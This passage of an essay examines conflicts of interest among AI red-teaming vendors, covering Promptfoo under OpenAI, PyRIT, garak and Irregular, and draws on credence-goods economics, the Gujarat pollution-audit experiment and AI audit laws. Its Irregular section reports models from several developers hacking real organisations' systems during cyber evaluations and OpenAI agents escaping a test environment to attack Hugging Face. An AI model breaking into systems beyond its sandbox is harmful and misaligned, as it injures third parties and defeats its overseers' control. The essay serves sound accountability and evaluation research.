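SPLX and Cisco tested other companies' models, but Promptfoo's users may now be testing models made by its owner, OpenAI. When OpenAI announced the purchase in March 2026, it planned to build Promptfoo's automated red teaming into Frontier, its platform for developing and running AI agents. A company that uses Frontier with an OpenAI model could then get the model, the platform, the test and the compliance record from one supplier, which is a clear case of the self-review threat.

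OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo also promised to keep serving existing customers and to support "a diverse range of providers and models", but OpenAI made no such commitment about rival models in its announcement. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, OpenAI pledged on social media to keep the current licence and to support existing customers. The article also cites Promptfoo's claim that teams at Anthropic and Google used the tool, and these teams have the most reason to care whether the promises hold.

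As promised, Promptfoo is still open source, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. Agent Security Index lists a new release on 25 October 2026, more than seven months after the announcement. Promptfoo's instructions cover dozens of model providers, including rivals of OpenAI. If OpenAI broke that promise, users could continue with a copy of the code.

However, the code is only part of the product. According to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, Promptfoo's servers generate the attacks and grade the replies by default. Some groups of tests, including those for bias, medicine and finance, work only through Promptfoo's service. A copy of the code would not include that service, or show outsiders how it chooses its attacks or whether it has changed since the purchase. The service also needs a description of the application under test to generate attacks. A developer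 competing with OpenAI may not want to send one to a company that OpenAI owns.

Promptfoo's default models also come from OpenAI. *Red team Configuration* lists GPT-5 as the default model for writing attacks, and *About the Grader* lists it as the default judge. Users can choose other models for both jobs, but Promptfoo recommends staying with OpenAI, warning that providers such as Anthropic may disable the account of anyone who generates harmful test cases with their models. The warning may be accurate, but as a result, many tests of Anthropic's Claude models will probably use an OpenAI model both to write the attacks and to score the responses.

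This arrangement predates OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo. A Microsoft guide from October 2025 or earlier, for a Microsoft tool that runs Promptfoo, required a judge model from OpenAI or from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Promptfoo also had a stake in its findings before the purchase. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes a Promptfoo feature that turns weaknesses found in a scan into rules for blocking similar attacks.

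OpenAI, which owns Promptfoo, now gains or loses from comparisons between its own models and those of its rivals. Suppose the retailer runs the same attacks on a GPT model and a Claude model, and the GPT model has the lower attack success rate. The GPT model may be safer, or the GPT-5 judge may be more lenient towards replies written in a familiar style. The judge could also have the opposite bias and recognise harm more easily in a style it knows. Chouldechova and her colleagues showed that judges' errors vary with the model under test, but nobody has published a test of whether Promptfoo's judge favours OpenAI's models.

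The retailer can check its own scan for this by having a judge from another developer grade the same replies, then having a person read the ones that the two judges grade differently. If the ranking of the two models changes with the judge, the retailer should not use that score to choose between them.

Promptfoo's instructions for replacing the judge conflict. According to one page, the "redteam.provider" setting controls both the attacks and the grading, but according to another, it controls only the grading. Anyone who needs a scan free of OpenAI's models should confirm in the logs which model the scan used for each task.

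### The interests behind PyRIT and garak

The makers of the other two well-known free tools have similar conflicts. Microsoft, which maintains PyRIT, sells content filters and, through its cloud service, OpenAI's models. Nvidia, which maintains garak, makes the Nemotron models and the NeMo Guardrails software. Either tool may therefore be used to test something its maker supplies, and can find problems that its maker claims to fix with a filter.

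Fox's scan of the shopping chatbot shows how this can happen without bad intent. Hermes 3 did worse than an OpenAI model behind Microsoft's filter, and Fox suggested Microsoft's guardrail as the remedy. But both the model and the protection changed between the two scans, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from the filter.

Brokman and his colleagues' comparison provides a rough check for favouritism. PyRIT, Microsoft's tool, reported a much lower jailbreak rate than garak did for GPT-4o, a model Microsoft sells. But PyRIT's rates for Llama 3 and Command R were slightly lower still, so its low rates were not limited to GPT-4o. The test covered old versions, though, and the Fujitsu researchers were not looking for favouritism.

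Garak and Promptfoo both remain open source, with new releases in September and October 2026, according to Agent Security Index. Open source code doesn't remove the makers' conflict of interest, but it lets outsiders look for its effects. Most of garak's default judges are fixed rules, so anyone can run them on saved replies and get the same verdicts, which is how Erez and his co-authors could identify the categories in which those judges go wrong. A Promptfoo user who relies on the default service can read the final scores and the judge's reasons, but can't rerun the service that wrote the attacks. A buyer worried about a maker's interests is better off with a tool whose attacks and judging rules the buyer can save and rerun.

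The researchers who found garak's errors worked for a company that sold its own scanner. Without that commercial interest, the errors might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Testers that model developers hire

Unlike a scanner vendor, Irregular tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and its clients are the companies that develop those models. Wanting to keep those clients could compromise its independence, even if it has no guardrail to sell.

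In 2026, models from four developers broke into real computer systems during Irregular's tests. Many of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. The models should have had no access to the internet, but they did. The developers disclosed this one by one:

- At the end of July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.
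- On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that a "testing-environment misconfiguration" by Irregular had let its models reach the internet. One of them compromised a website that had the same name as the target in the exercise.
- On 5 August, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for an incident in which its model exploited a weakness in another company's service, as Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, reported.
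- On 18 September, news broke that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model inadvertently broke into three companies' systems in May, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

These incidents were separate from the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. That escape did not involve any such mistake by Irregular.

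The accounts distribute the blame differently, since a "misunderstanding" involves two parties and a "misconfiguration by Irregular" puts the fault on Irregular alone. Constantin attributes the claim of a misunderstanding to OpenAI's account as well. Irregular described the first three cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. Martin points out that this fits poorly with Anthropic's description of one model going to "extensive lengths" to carry out its attack. Each party had a reason for its wording, because the developers looked better if a supplier was at fault and Irregular looked better if a simple mistake caused the damage.

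In August, Irregular published its own review of the incidents, which blamed "human oversight", according to Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company usually has only 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, and that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled access to the internet. Both points are plausible. A model that can't reach anything outside the test may look less capable than it would be for a real attacker. But short deadlines and realistic conditions are good reasons to check the connection before each run, and they don't explain why nobody did so here.

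One critic quoted by The Record objected that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The review included no dates, no names of those responsible for the corrections, and no criteria that an outsider could use to check them. Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing but set no publication date. The self-review threat also applies here, because the firm that made the mistake investigated it and announced that no problems remained.

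On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, because its investigation was continuing. In September, Irregular confirmed that all four companies' breaches, including Google's, were part of one issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July. If that is right, it had already told Google when Martin asked. Irregular may have owed its client confidentiality, but the public did not find out until Google disclosed the breach six weeks later.

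A client can find this kind of information without depending on the tester. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in its own models. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which they could have obtained internet access, and found the three incidents. Meta, by contrast, learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*.

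The incidents raise doubts about some of the test results, but they don't show that Irregular skewed its findings to please a client. A model that attacked a real website because the site's name matched the practice target's was not doing the exercise Irregular had designed. Its score from that run would be poor evidence of how it handles that exercise, and the developer would need to repeat the run under the right conditions.

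The shared supplier also matters to buyers. As Constantin argues, much of the pattern across the announcements came from one problem at one supplier, but someone who read the first three could have taken them for separate discoveries about three different models. Likewise, if four developers publish reassuring results from the same tester, a mistake in that tester's environment could affect all four.

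Developers have begun to let outside testers work more closely with them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Its protocols address conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In Irregular's case, an earlier agreement on publication could have settled who would tell the public, and how soon.

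## Evidence from other trades on inspectors with a stake in the result

Mechanics, doctors and pollution auditors also make judgments that affect their own income. Economists have studied these trades with models and experiments, and have sometimes compared an inspector's report with an independent measurement. This evidence applies to AI red teaming only by analogy, but it shows how badly a conflict of interest can distort reports and what can reduce the distortion.

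### Credence goods

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) begin *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* by advising car owners to ask the mechanic to put any replaced part in the boot. The owner can then check that the mechanic replaced it, and perhaps that it was broken. Car repair is a credence good, meaning a good or service whose seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. If the car runs after the mechanic puts in a new engine, the owner can't tell whether a new fuse would have been enough.

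Such a seller can cheat the furniture retailer in three ways:

- **Undertreatment:** the retailer needs an expensive fix but gets a cheap one. It pays for a rewritten system prompt, and customers can still talk the chatbot into refunds.
- **Overtreatment:** the retailer gets an expensive fix but needed only a cheap one. It buys a guardrail when a better prompt would have been enough.
- **Overcharging:** the retailer pays for an expensive fix but gets a cheap one, such as a standard filter billed as custom work.

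A car owner notices an inadequate repair because the car still doesn't work, but the retailer may not notice an inadequate fix until an attacker finds the remaining weakness, which could take months.

*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck et al., explains that some economists use the term differently, for goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. A scan can be a credence good in both senses, because the retailer may not know whether it needs the guardrail the seller recommends and can't easily see how thorough the scan was.

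### How one seller can diagnose and repair honestly

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a buyer has either a minor problem or a major one, and only the seller can tell which. The seller has no reason to lie if it earns the same amount from either fix:

P − C = p − c

P and C are the price and cost of the major fix, and p and c are those of the minor one. Suppose a prompt rewrite costs the seller £1,000 and a guardrail costs £6,000. If the seller charges £2,000 above cost for either, it earns £2,000 whichever it recommends. If it charges 50% above cost, it earns £500 on the prompt and £3,000 on the guardrail, so it earns £2,500 more by selling a guardrail to a retailer that needs only a prompt rewrite.

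In the model, sellers voluntarily choose equal mark-ups because buyers can work out from the prices which fix a seller would rather sell. This requires buyers to know the sellers' costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. Buyers must also have similar needs and be able to verify which fix they received. If their needs differ, a seller with market power may diagnose some buyers honestly and sell the others the expensive fix whether or not they need it.

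Liability can take the place of verification. If the seller must pay when a fix is too weak, it can charge the same price whatever the problem turns out to be. It then has no reason to exaggerate, and it will choose the cheapest fix that works. This also requires buyers to stay with the seller who made the diagnosis. A red-teaming company could offer such a contract by charging a fixed fee and covering any refunds the chatbot wrongly grants. But the retailer might rewrite the prompt a month later and cause the next failure itself. Car repairers have the same difficulty with long warranties, since an owner with full cover has little reason to look after the car.

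When buyers can't verify the work and the seller isn't liable for it, the seller profits most by supplying the cheap fix and charging for the expensive one. Buyers expect this and may stop buying.

Equal mark-ups are hard to achieve even for cars, because few drivers would accept the same profit on a fuse as on an engine. They are even harder to achieve for software, because supplying one more customer with an existing guardrail may cost the seller very little, so nearly the whole price is mark-up. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest choosing an expert with a long queue, since a busy mechanic loses other work by doing an unnecessary job. That advice suits a consultant who rewrites prompts by hand, but a company can sell a software guardrail to one customer without turning away the next.

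### When a separate tester is worth the cost

If one company tests and another repairs, the tester earns nothing by exaggerating. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies for this reason. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) presents a model in which a single seller can't always be given the right incentives when a failed cheap fix causes a costly delay. In the same model, the best outcome is always achievable if the buyer can hire different people for diagnosis and treatment.

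Separation adds cost when the two jobs overlap. A mechanic who has opened a gearbox to find the fault can repair it there and then, while a second mechanic would have to open it again. Dulleck and Kerschbamer work out when a market might split anyway, with some sellers handling only minor problems and others the major ones. Their condition applies where sellers are liable for weak fixes but buyers can't verify which fix they received:

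d < (1 − h)(C − c)

Here d is the cost of a diagnosis, and h is the share of buyers with a major problem. If h is 30% and the major fix costs £5,000 more to supply, the market can split when d is below £3,500. Buyers with a major problem then pay for two diagnoses. If each diagnosis costs £1,000, the duplication adds an average of £300 per buyer across all buyers.

A second diagnosis is probably cheaper for a chatbot than for a gearbox, because the retailer can give another tester a copy without taking anything apart. For a scan of text replies, the retailer may only need to provide access. Testing refunds takes more preparation, because the new tester has to understand the payment software and use dummy accounts. In that case, it may be cheaper to let the original tester advise on repairs and pay someone else to check the results.

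### Two incentives that pull in opposite directions

Hiring a separate tester removes the incentive to overstate problems to sell fixes, but the tester still has an incentive to understate them because it wants the retailer to renew its contract.

A simple model shows how these incentives combine. Let M be the extra profit from fixes that a seller expects if its report makes problems look worse. Let R be the extra profit from renewals that it expects if its report makes them look better. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that exaggerating costs the seller R in lost renewals, and that understating costs it M in lost sales of fixes. The expected cost of being caught is q × L, where q is the chance of being caught and L is the resulting loss. Then:

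- overstating pays if M − R > q × L
- understating pays if R − M > q × L

If neither inequality holds, honesty pays best.

Suppose an alarming report raises the chance of selling a guardrail by 20 percentage points, and the seller would make £30,000 on the sale, so M is £6,000. A reassuring report raises the chance of renewing a £20,000 contract by the same amount, so R is £4,000. Overstating the risk therefore earns the seller a net £2,000 on average. If being caught would cost the seller £20,000, the chance of being caught must be at least 10% to cancel that gain.

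A seller that offers only testing has no fixes to sell, so M is zero and it gains the full £4,000 by understating. The chance of being caught would have to reach 20% to remove this gain. With these invented figures, the testing-only seller needs closer checking than the one that also sells a guardrail. Other figures would reverse the result, but removing one conflict of interest can leave the other with nothing to offset it.

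Many sellers would never consider lying for profit, but the same incentive can still affect honest decisions, such as whether to spend another day on an attack.

### Garages, computer shops and hospitals

Some evidence suggests that people who sell treatments overstate the need for them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. They also cite research showing that the number of caesarean births responds to how much more insurers pay for them than for other births. Neither result proves that doctors misled anyone. Doctors' families, for example, may be healthier or warier of surgery.

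An experiment can rule out such explanations if the researchers know the true problem in advance. In 2016, Kerschbamer and co-authors reported an experiment in which they created a fault in computers and took them to repair shops. They told some of the shops that insurance would pay. Those shops charged considerably more, mainly because they replaced parts unnecessarily and billed for extra working time. Customers have less reason to question a bill they don't pay themselves, and this could also apply to a department that buys a guardrail with someone else's budget.

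Vehicle emissions tests show the opposite pressure. In 1998, Hubbard found that private inspectors in California tended to help cars pass, even though many garages can repair the cars they fail, which gives them a reason to fail more. Drivers mostly want a pass, and they can go to another garage. In 2013, Bennett and co-authors found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. In the inequality, R was larger than M.

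More competition doesn't guarantee more honest reports. Health care studies conflict on whether competition reduces unnecessary treatment, according to *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand*. In Taiwan, doctors recommended less unnecessary treatment when their specialty had more doctors. In Japan, hospitals did more MRI scans when more nearby hospitals had MRI machines, because they needed to recover the cost of the equipment. As more companies sell red-teaming, they could compete by making their tests more accurate or by making them easier to pass.

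### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, but it rarely looked closely at the reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

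Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, so the factory no longer did.
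- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. Duflo and her colleagues call these repeat visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the backchecks.

The researchers also arranged backchecks at some factories under the old system, which showed how inaccurate the usual reports were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the backchecks. They also reported fewer very low readings than the backchecks found. An auditor who hadn't measured anything could write down a figure that looked legal and unremarkable.

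Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms reduced false reports by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed group still reported 39% of factories as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Factories with more honest auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Some of this difference came from a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were also the most likely to have their electricity cut off. Accurate reports seem to have led to repairs mainly where owners feared a penalty, which may help explain why so many of the AI flaws that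 Cobalt's testers reported stayed unfixed.

### What each change contributed

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment and backchecks each contributed. But better auditors joining the reformed group can't explain the result, because several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one.

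Higher pay alone probably can't either. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, but average pay rose by only 21,000. Without backchecks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

The evidence on accuracy pay is somewhat stronger. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But the researchers introduced it for the whole group at once, and auditors also received new sets of factories that year, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

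There is also tentative evidence for backchecks. Auditors at factories under the old system reported more accurately if they had recently had a surprise backcheck, perhaps because learning that one could happen there made them more careful.

Random assignment and central payment removed most of R in the inequality, because a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Backchecks raised q, the chance of being caught. Accuracy pay raised L by up to 17,500 rupees per audit. Duflo and her colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would continue to bring in business despite the backchecks.

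### Which distortions a buyer of AI tests can catch

A seller that invents a flaw takes a considerable risk, because the retailer can replay the reported attack from its transcript, much as a car owner can inspect the part a mechanic replaced. Other distortions are harder to detect.

| Distortion | Who gains | What the buyer can do | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented flaw | Seller of fixes | Repeat the attack and read the replies | Well, with enough tries |
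| Unnecessary fix | Seller of fixes | Try a cheaper fix first and repeat the attacks | Fairly well |
| Inflated severity | Seller of fixes | Have someone with nothing to sell rate the same transcripts | Partly, because honest raters disagree |
| Success recorded as a failure | Tester seeking renewal | Read a random sample of the full log | Fairly well, if the seller provides the log |
| Omitted test | Tester seeking renewal | Plant known flaws, or hire a second tester | Partly, because the buyer has to guess what is missing |

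The value of q differs in each row. A seller that wanted to exaggerate would do better to describe a real but harmless jailbreak as critical than to invent one. In their reports, SPLX and Cisco did not need to invent flaws to recommend guardrails that neither company had tested on the model in question.

Omitted tests are the hardest to find because they leave no transcript. Duflo and her colleagues mention a theoretical contract, proposed by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. The retailer could do this with a copy of its chatbot, for example by removing the instruction that protects customers' addresses or by letting the chatbot accept a false claim of manager approval. Suppose the tester has skipped 40% of the categories it agreed to test. If the retailer plants three flaws in categories it picks independently at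 random, the chance that at least one falls in a skipped category is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If the tester misses a planted flaw, it may have skipped the category or tested it badly, but either way the retailer learns that the report is incomplete.

### Where the comparison with other trades breaks down

A scanner treats every customer much the same, while an auditor can be lenient with one factory and strict with another. Any bias in a scanner is more likely to be in its default attacks, judges and severity thresholds. Such bias affects more users but is easier to study, because one outside team can examine a tool for all of them, as Erez and his co-authors did with garak. Manual testing and consulting are more like the work of Gujarat's auditors.

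Pollution is also easier to measure than harm from a chatbot. The auditors and the engineering colleges used the same equipment and compared their readings with a legal limit, but two honest people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply breaks a rule. If a tester's pay depended on matching a second tester's severity ratings, the tester might learn to predict those ratings instead of reporting its own judgment.

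The buyer's reason for testing also matters. Gujarat's factories bought audits because the law required them, and many had no use for accurate results. A retailer that wants to find flaws before customers do has good reason to want accurate results. If the team that built the chatbot orders a test to satisfy the board, the team is in a position closer to a factory's. The board could copy part of the Gujarat reform by choosing and paying the tester itself.

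Duflo and her colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they cite a similar pattern in finance. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Evidence about AI testers' incentives would be more useful than any of these comparisons. Brokman, Erez, Gao and their co-authors measured how often judges make mistakes, but they did not vary who paid for a test or what else the tester could sell. Researchers could adapt the computer repair experiment by building a chatbot with known flaws and sending identical copies to many red-teaming companies. They would tell some companies that the customer was also looking for a guardrail, and others that it had already bought one elsewhere. If the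 first group gave higher severity ratings, that would be direct evidence of exaggeration. The researchers could also tell half of each group that the customer needed a clean report for a regulator, and count how many of the known flaws each company left out.

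## What independence rules require

The Gujarat reforms changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Laws and standards for other testers deal with the same arrangements, and some also limit what else a tester may sell and who may own it. Four questions make them easier to compare:

1. May the tester sell fixes to the same client?
2. May the tester own, or belong to, the company that makes what it tests?
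3. Who chooses and pays the tester?
4. Who checks the tester's work?

### Whom the rules cover

The best-known model for independence rules comes from accounting. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it. Section 201 of the act limits what other services auditors may sell to the listed companies they audit. If the furniture retailer is listed in the US, the section applies to the audit of its accounts but not to a test of its chatbot.

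ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for organisations that inspect products, processes or services. The current edition came out in March 2026. ISO (2026) describes the main change as a reduction from three classes of inspection body to two, type A and type non-A. Inspection bodies accredited under the 2012 edition have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The retailer could require its tester to meet this standard, but only by writing it into the contract.

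Article 31 of the EU's AI Act covers "notified bodies", which EU governments authorise to assess high-risk AI systems. Providers may assess many high-risk systems themselves, and a chatbot that answers questions about sofas would not normally be high-risk. The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, unless they search and can't find a qualified one. Both the code and the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary.

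Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The act requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The term covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. The retailer stays outside the law, however large it grows, as long as it only rents a model. Neither California nor New York requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Congress may consider them too, since two federal legislators have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

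The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework, but doesn't have to attack a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside testers. The law's limits on financial ties apply only to the auditor, so they would not cover a company like Irregular, which tests models for their developers.

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who sells a "covered AI audit" to register with the state from 2029. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a scan that the retailer orders to look for refund tricks would probably not count. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but it does not require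 anyone to hire one.

The rules that apply to ordinary companies are narrower or optional. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit each year, but the audit covers bias, not security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants providers of AI applications to have an independent assessment at least once a year, and in its guidelines it tells auditors to look for records of red teaming. For most buyers of scanners, these rules are mainly useful as models for a contract.

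| Rule | May the tester sell fixes to the client? | May it have ties to the maker? | Who chooses and pays? | Who checks the tester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Not the services that section 201 prohibits | No, under related independence rules | The client pays; its board's audit committee chooses | A national oversight board |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | Not if it supplies or maintains the item inspected | Not if they could influence the result | Usually the client | An accreditation body |
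| ISO/IEC 17020, type non-A | Yes, but normally through different people | Yes, with safeguards | Usually the client | An accreditation body |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Not consultancy that could compromise its judgement | No, nor to the maker's competitors | The provider | A national authority |
| Illinois SB 315 | No explicit ban | No financial interest in either direction | The developer, for a fee that can't depend on the result | No routine inspection; the state receives a redacted report |
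| California AB 1405 | It may not audit its own work | Not if they would impair its independence | Usually the client | A state agency, mainly after complaints |
| California SB 813 | It must manage conflicts of interest | No operational or management dependence | The client may pay, but not according to the result | A state agency, which can withdraw the designation |

### Selling fixes to the client

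Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists eight kinds of service that an auditor may not sell to a company while auditing it, and lets the oversight board add more. One is designing the client's financial information systems. An auditor that did so would later have to judge figures produced by its own system, a problem known as the self-review threat. A similar rule for AI would stop a red-teaming company from designing a bank's guardrail and then certifying the chatbot it protects. Auditors may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

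California's AB 1405 is narrower. An auditor may not evaluate anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. Its report must describe reasonable measures for each deficiency, where appropriate, but the law doesn't expressly stop the auditor from then selling those measures. The law's general ban on interests that would impair the auditor's independence might prevent such sales in some cases.

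An auditor that sells a guardrail can't audit it the following year, which makes the sale less attractive. Suppose a guardrail would bring in a profit of £30,000 but cost the auditor a £20,000 audit contract that it would otherwise have kept. The sale is then worth only £10,000. If an alarming report raises the chance of a sale by 20 percentage points, the auditor gains £2,000 on average from writing one, instead of £6,000 without the rule. If a reassuring report raises the chance of renewal by the same amount, it is worth £4,000. With these invented figures, the rule removes the auditor's overall incentive to exaggerate problems but leaves it with a reason to play them down.

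Illinois is less clear, because SB 315 bars a "financial interest" between auditor and developer without defining the term. If the term covers only shares or loans, the auditor could earn more from advising the developer than from auditing it. The auditor must at least disclose its procedures for handling conflicts of interest and any conflicts held by staff working on the audit.

The ISO standard covers past sales more clearly than future ones. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, a type A inspector may not design, supply, install or maintain the item it inspects. A company that had supplied the retailer's guardrail therefore couldn't inspect the protected chatbot as a type A body. One that only hoped to sell a guardrail afterwards might not break any of the specific bans, so an accreditation body would have to decide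 whether that hope conflicted with the inspector's "independence of judgment and integrity", which the standard also protects.

A type non-A body may both supply an item and inspect it, as long as it separates the two activities and normally uses different people for each. This makes sense for a consultant who rewrites a system prompt by hand, since a colleague can test the new version. It helps much less when the same software recommends a guardrail and then measures how well the guardrail works, because having a different employee supervise each step doesn't make the measurement independent. The seller would also need a separate judge or a separate set of attacks.

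### Ownership and rivals

Under the ISO standard, a type A body may not belong to a company that makes the item inspected or "similar competitive items". It may share an owner with such a company only if the owner can't influence the result.

The wording on competing items matters for Promptfoo because OpenAI owns it. A testing service run by Promptfoo would have trouble qualifying as type A for Claude models as well as GPT models, unless OpenAI could show that it had no influence over the results. The AI Act similarly requires a notified body to be independent of both the provider and its competitors. SB 315 covers financial interests between the developer and its auditor but does not mention competitors.

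The retailer's own testers could not be type A either, because the retailer owns and uses the chatbot, but they could still meet the requirements for type non-A. The final draft of the standard, available from iTeh Standards as *Conformity assessment*, applies the same duty of impartiality to both types. However, the reader has to rely more on a type non-A organisation's internal safeguards.

Job offers can also create ties. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client during an audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that restriction. An auditor can therefore apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends, and hoping for a job there could still make them more lenient.

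### Choosing and paying the tester

None of these rules has a regulator choose the tester or assigns testers at random. SB 315 lets the developer choose the auditor and pay it, as long as the result affects neither whether the auditor is paid nor how much. SB 813 has a similar condition and also requires fees to be at reasonable market rates. The ISO standard applies the principle to staff, whose pay may not influence what they find.

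A ban on payment by result prevents obvious arrangements such as a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor next year. An auditor paid a fixed fee of $1 million could still lose the next $1 million by writing a harsh report. The rules therefore do little about the incentive to understate problems, which is probably more serious than the incentive to overstate them when a developer needs an audit to satisfy the law.

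Sarbanes-Oxley offers a partial remedy that a private company could copy. It requires the audit committee, whose members must be independent of management, to appoint the auditor and set its pay. The retailer's board could appoint the red-teaming company in the same way. The board might still prefer good news, but it has more to lose from a flaw discovered after launch than from a delay.

### Checking the tester

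Financial auditors face the closest supervision. The oversight board created by Sarbanes-Oxley inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. It can examine how an auditor reached a conclusion as well as what the auditor published.

The ISO standard requires an inspection body that discovers it has done faulty work to assess the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify clients and withdraw the work. The body must also make sure that any technology it uses, including AI, is suitable. The rule on faulty work would be especially useful for scanners. If an accredited tester learned that its judge was wrong about most requests for malware, as Erez and his co-authors found for garak's default judge, it would have to work out which old reports were affected, not just correct the judge in the next release. Accreditation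 doesn't guarantee that each finding is right, but it gives someone outside the company the authority to ask how it handled the mistake.

In Illinois, outsiders see much less. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must generally explain why. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full report. An official who suspected a poor audit might have to judge it from the parts the developer chose to release.

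AB 1405 relies mainly on complaints for enforcement. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. The state's accountancy board investigates licensed accountants, who may follow their own professional rules instead. But the audit report goes to the client, and a client that paid for a lenient audit has little reason to complain. Protection for whistleblowers inside the audit firm may therefore matter more than the complaints page.

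Two of the law's disclosure requirements would improve almost any contract for red teaming. An auditor has to describe the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable, which for a scanner should include the error rates of its judge. It also has to list what it didn't assess and any gaps in its access or evidence. An honest list would warn the retailer that nobody had tested the refund system. The requirement also means that a tester who dishonestly left the refund system off the list would have signed a false statement rather than just failed to mention it.

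### Criteria for buyers

The law leaves most buyers to protect themselves, so they need to know what to ask vendors. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026, is meant to help them tell serious testing from a packaged set of jailbreaks. Its criteria include reproducible findings, human review of the most severe findings, and scores that come with an explanation.

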